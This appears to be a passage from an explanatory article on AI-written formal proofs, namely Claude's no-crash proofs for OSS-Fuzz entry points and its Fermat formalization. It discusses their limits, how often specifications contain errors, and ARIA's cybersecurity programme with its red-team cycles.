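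The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes an input to the library. Claude proved that the compiled programs finish normally on every permitted input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The inputs can be almost 64 megabytes long, so the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, far too many for fuzzing to try them all.

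Software is the easier case partly because people made it. The verifier can work on the compiled program itself, and processor designers have decided what each instruction should do. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, adds that an attacker who can only send bits over a network has a limited set of ways in, which engineers can in principle describe completely. The ways a message might influence a person have no comparable limit. A crash is also easy to define without settling what people value.

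EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A program may call a library in a way that no entry point does, and most phones and servers use other types of processor, for which the compiled code is different. The test programs are also single-threaded, whereas many applications run several threads at once. The specification requires only that a library not crash, so one that displayed the wrong photograph would still satisfy it.

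Telling safe code from code with unknown flaws is therefore still hard, even in this favourable setting. A proof can rule out every memory error, including ones nobody has imagined, because "memory error" has a definition, but there is no such definition of "no flaws of any kind". For example, a program might return only correct answers but take slightly longer when a guessed password is nearly right, which could help an attacker find the password. A proof about crashes would not reveal this. ARIA's call excludes physical leaks of information, wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and attackers who trick people. ARIA estimates that attacks that need none of these account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

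### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, proofs took so much work to write that most verification was impractical. ARIA estimates that verifying 9,300 lines of code in seL4, an operating-system core, took about 27 person-years. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that Claude, working largely on its own, had written a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long.

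Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a small, verified proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the language model has to try again. But no similar program can reject a false assumption about the world or a specification that omits something people care about.

Mistakes in specifications are common even for small programs. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark for writing verified code and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. A typical risk is leaving out a requirement that seems too obvious to mention. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

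Sometimes existing material supplies the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating proofs from one computer language to another, which reads the original and generates the statement that a correct translation has to satisfy. AI models produced verified translations for 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook. "Does not crash" is also an easy specification to supply, since it applies to almost any program. A power grid or a medical adviser has no original to copy, so people have to decide what counts as safe. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and plans tools to help people examine them.

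AI assistance does change the trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. Claude's proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on a compiler having translated the program correctly. Engineers may likewise be able to verify a model of a grid with fewer of the simplifications they once made to keep the proof manageable. In Cherrier's terms, AI mainly improves theoretical and computational tractability. It can also help people write world models, suggest missing cases and search records for evidence. But the checker can't test whether those suggestions are right, so their value depends on the AI's reliability, which Ammann lists among the programme's open questions. Adding detail can also make a model harder to support with evidence, because every added part needs its own measurements.

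ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out how far this can go. Its call sets out eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and an independent red team then attacks it for a week. The first team reviews the red team's report and chooses its next target in discussion with ARIA. If the proof is correct and the red team still breaks in, the fault must be in the specification, the assumptions about what attackers can do, or something underneath the verified code.
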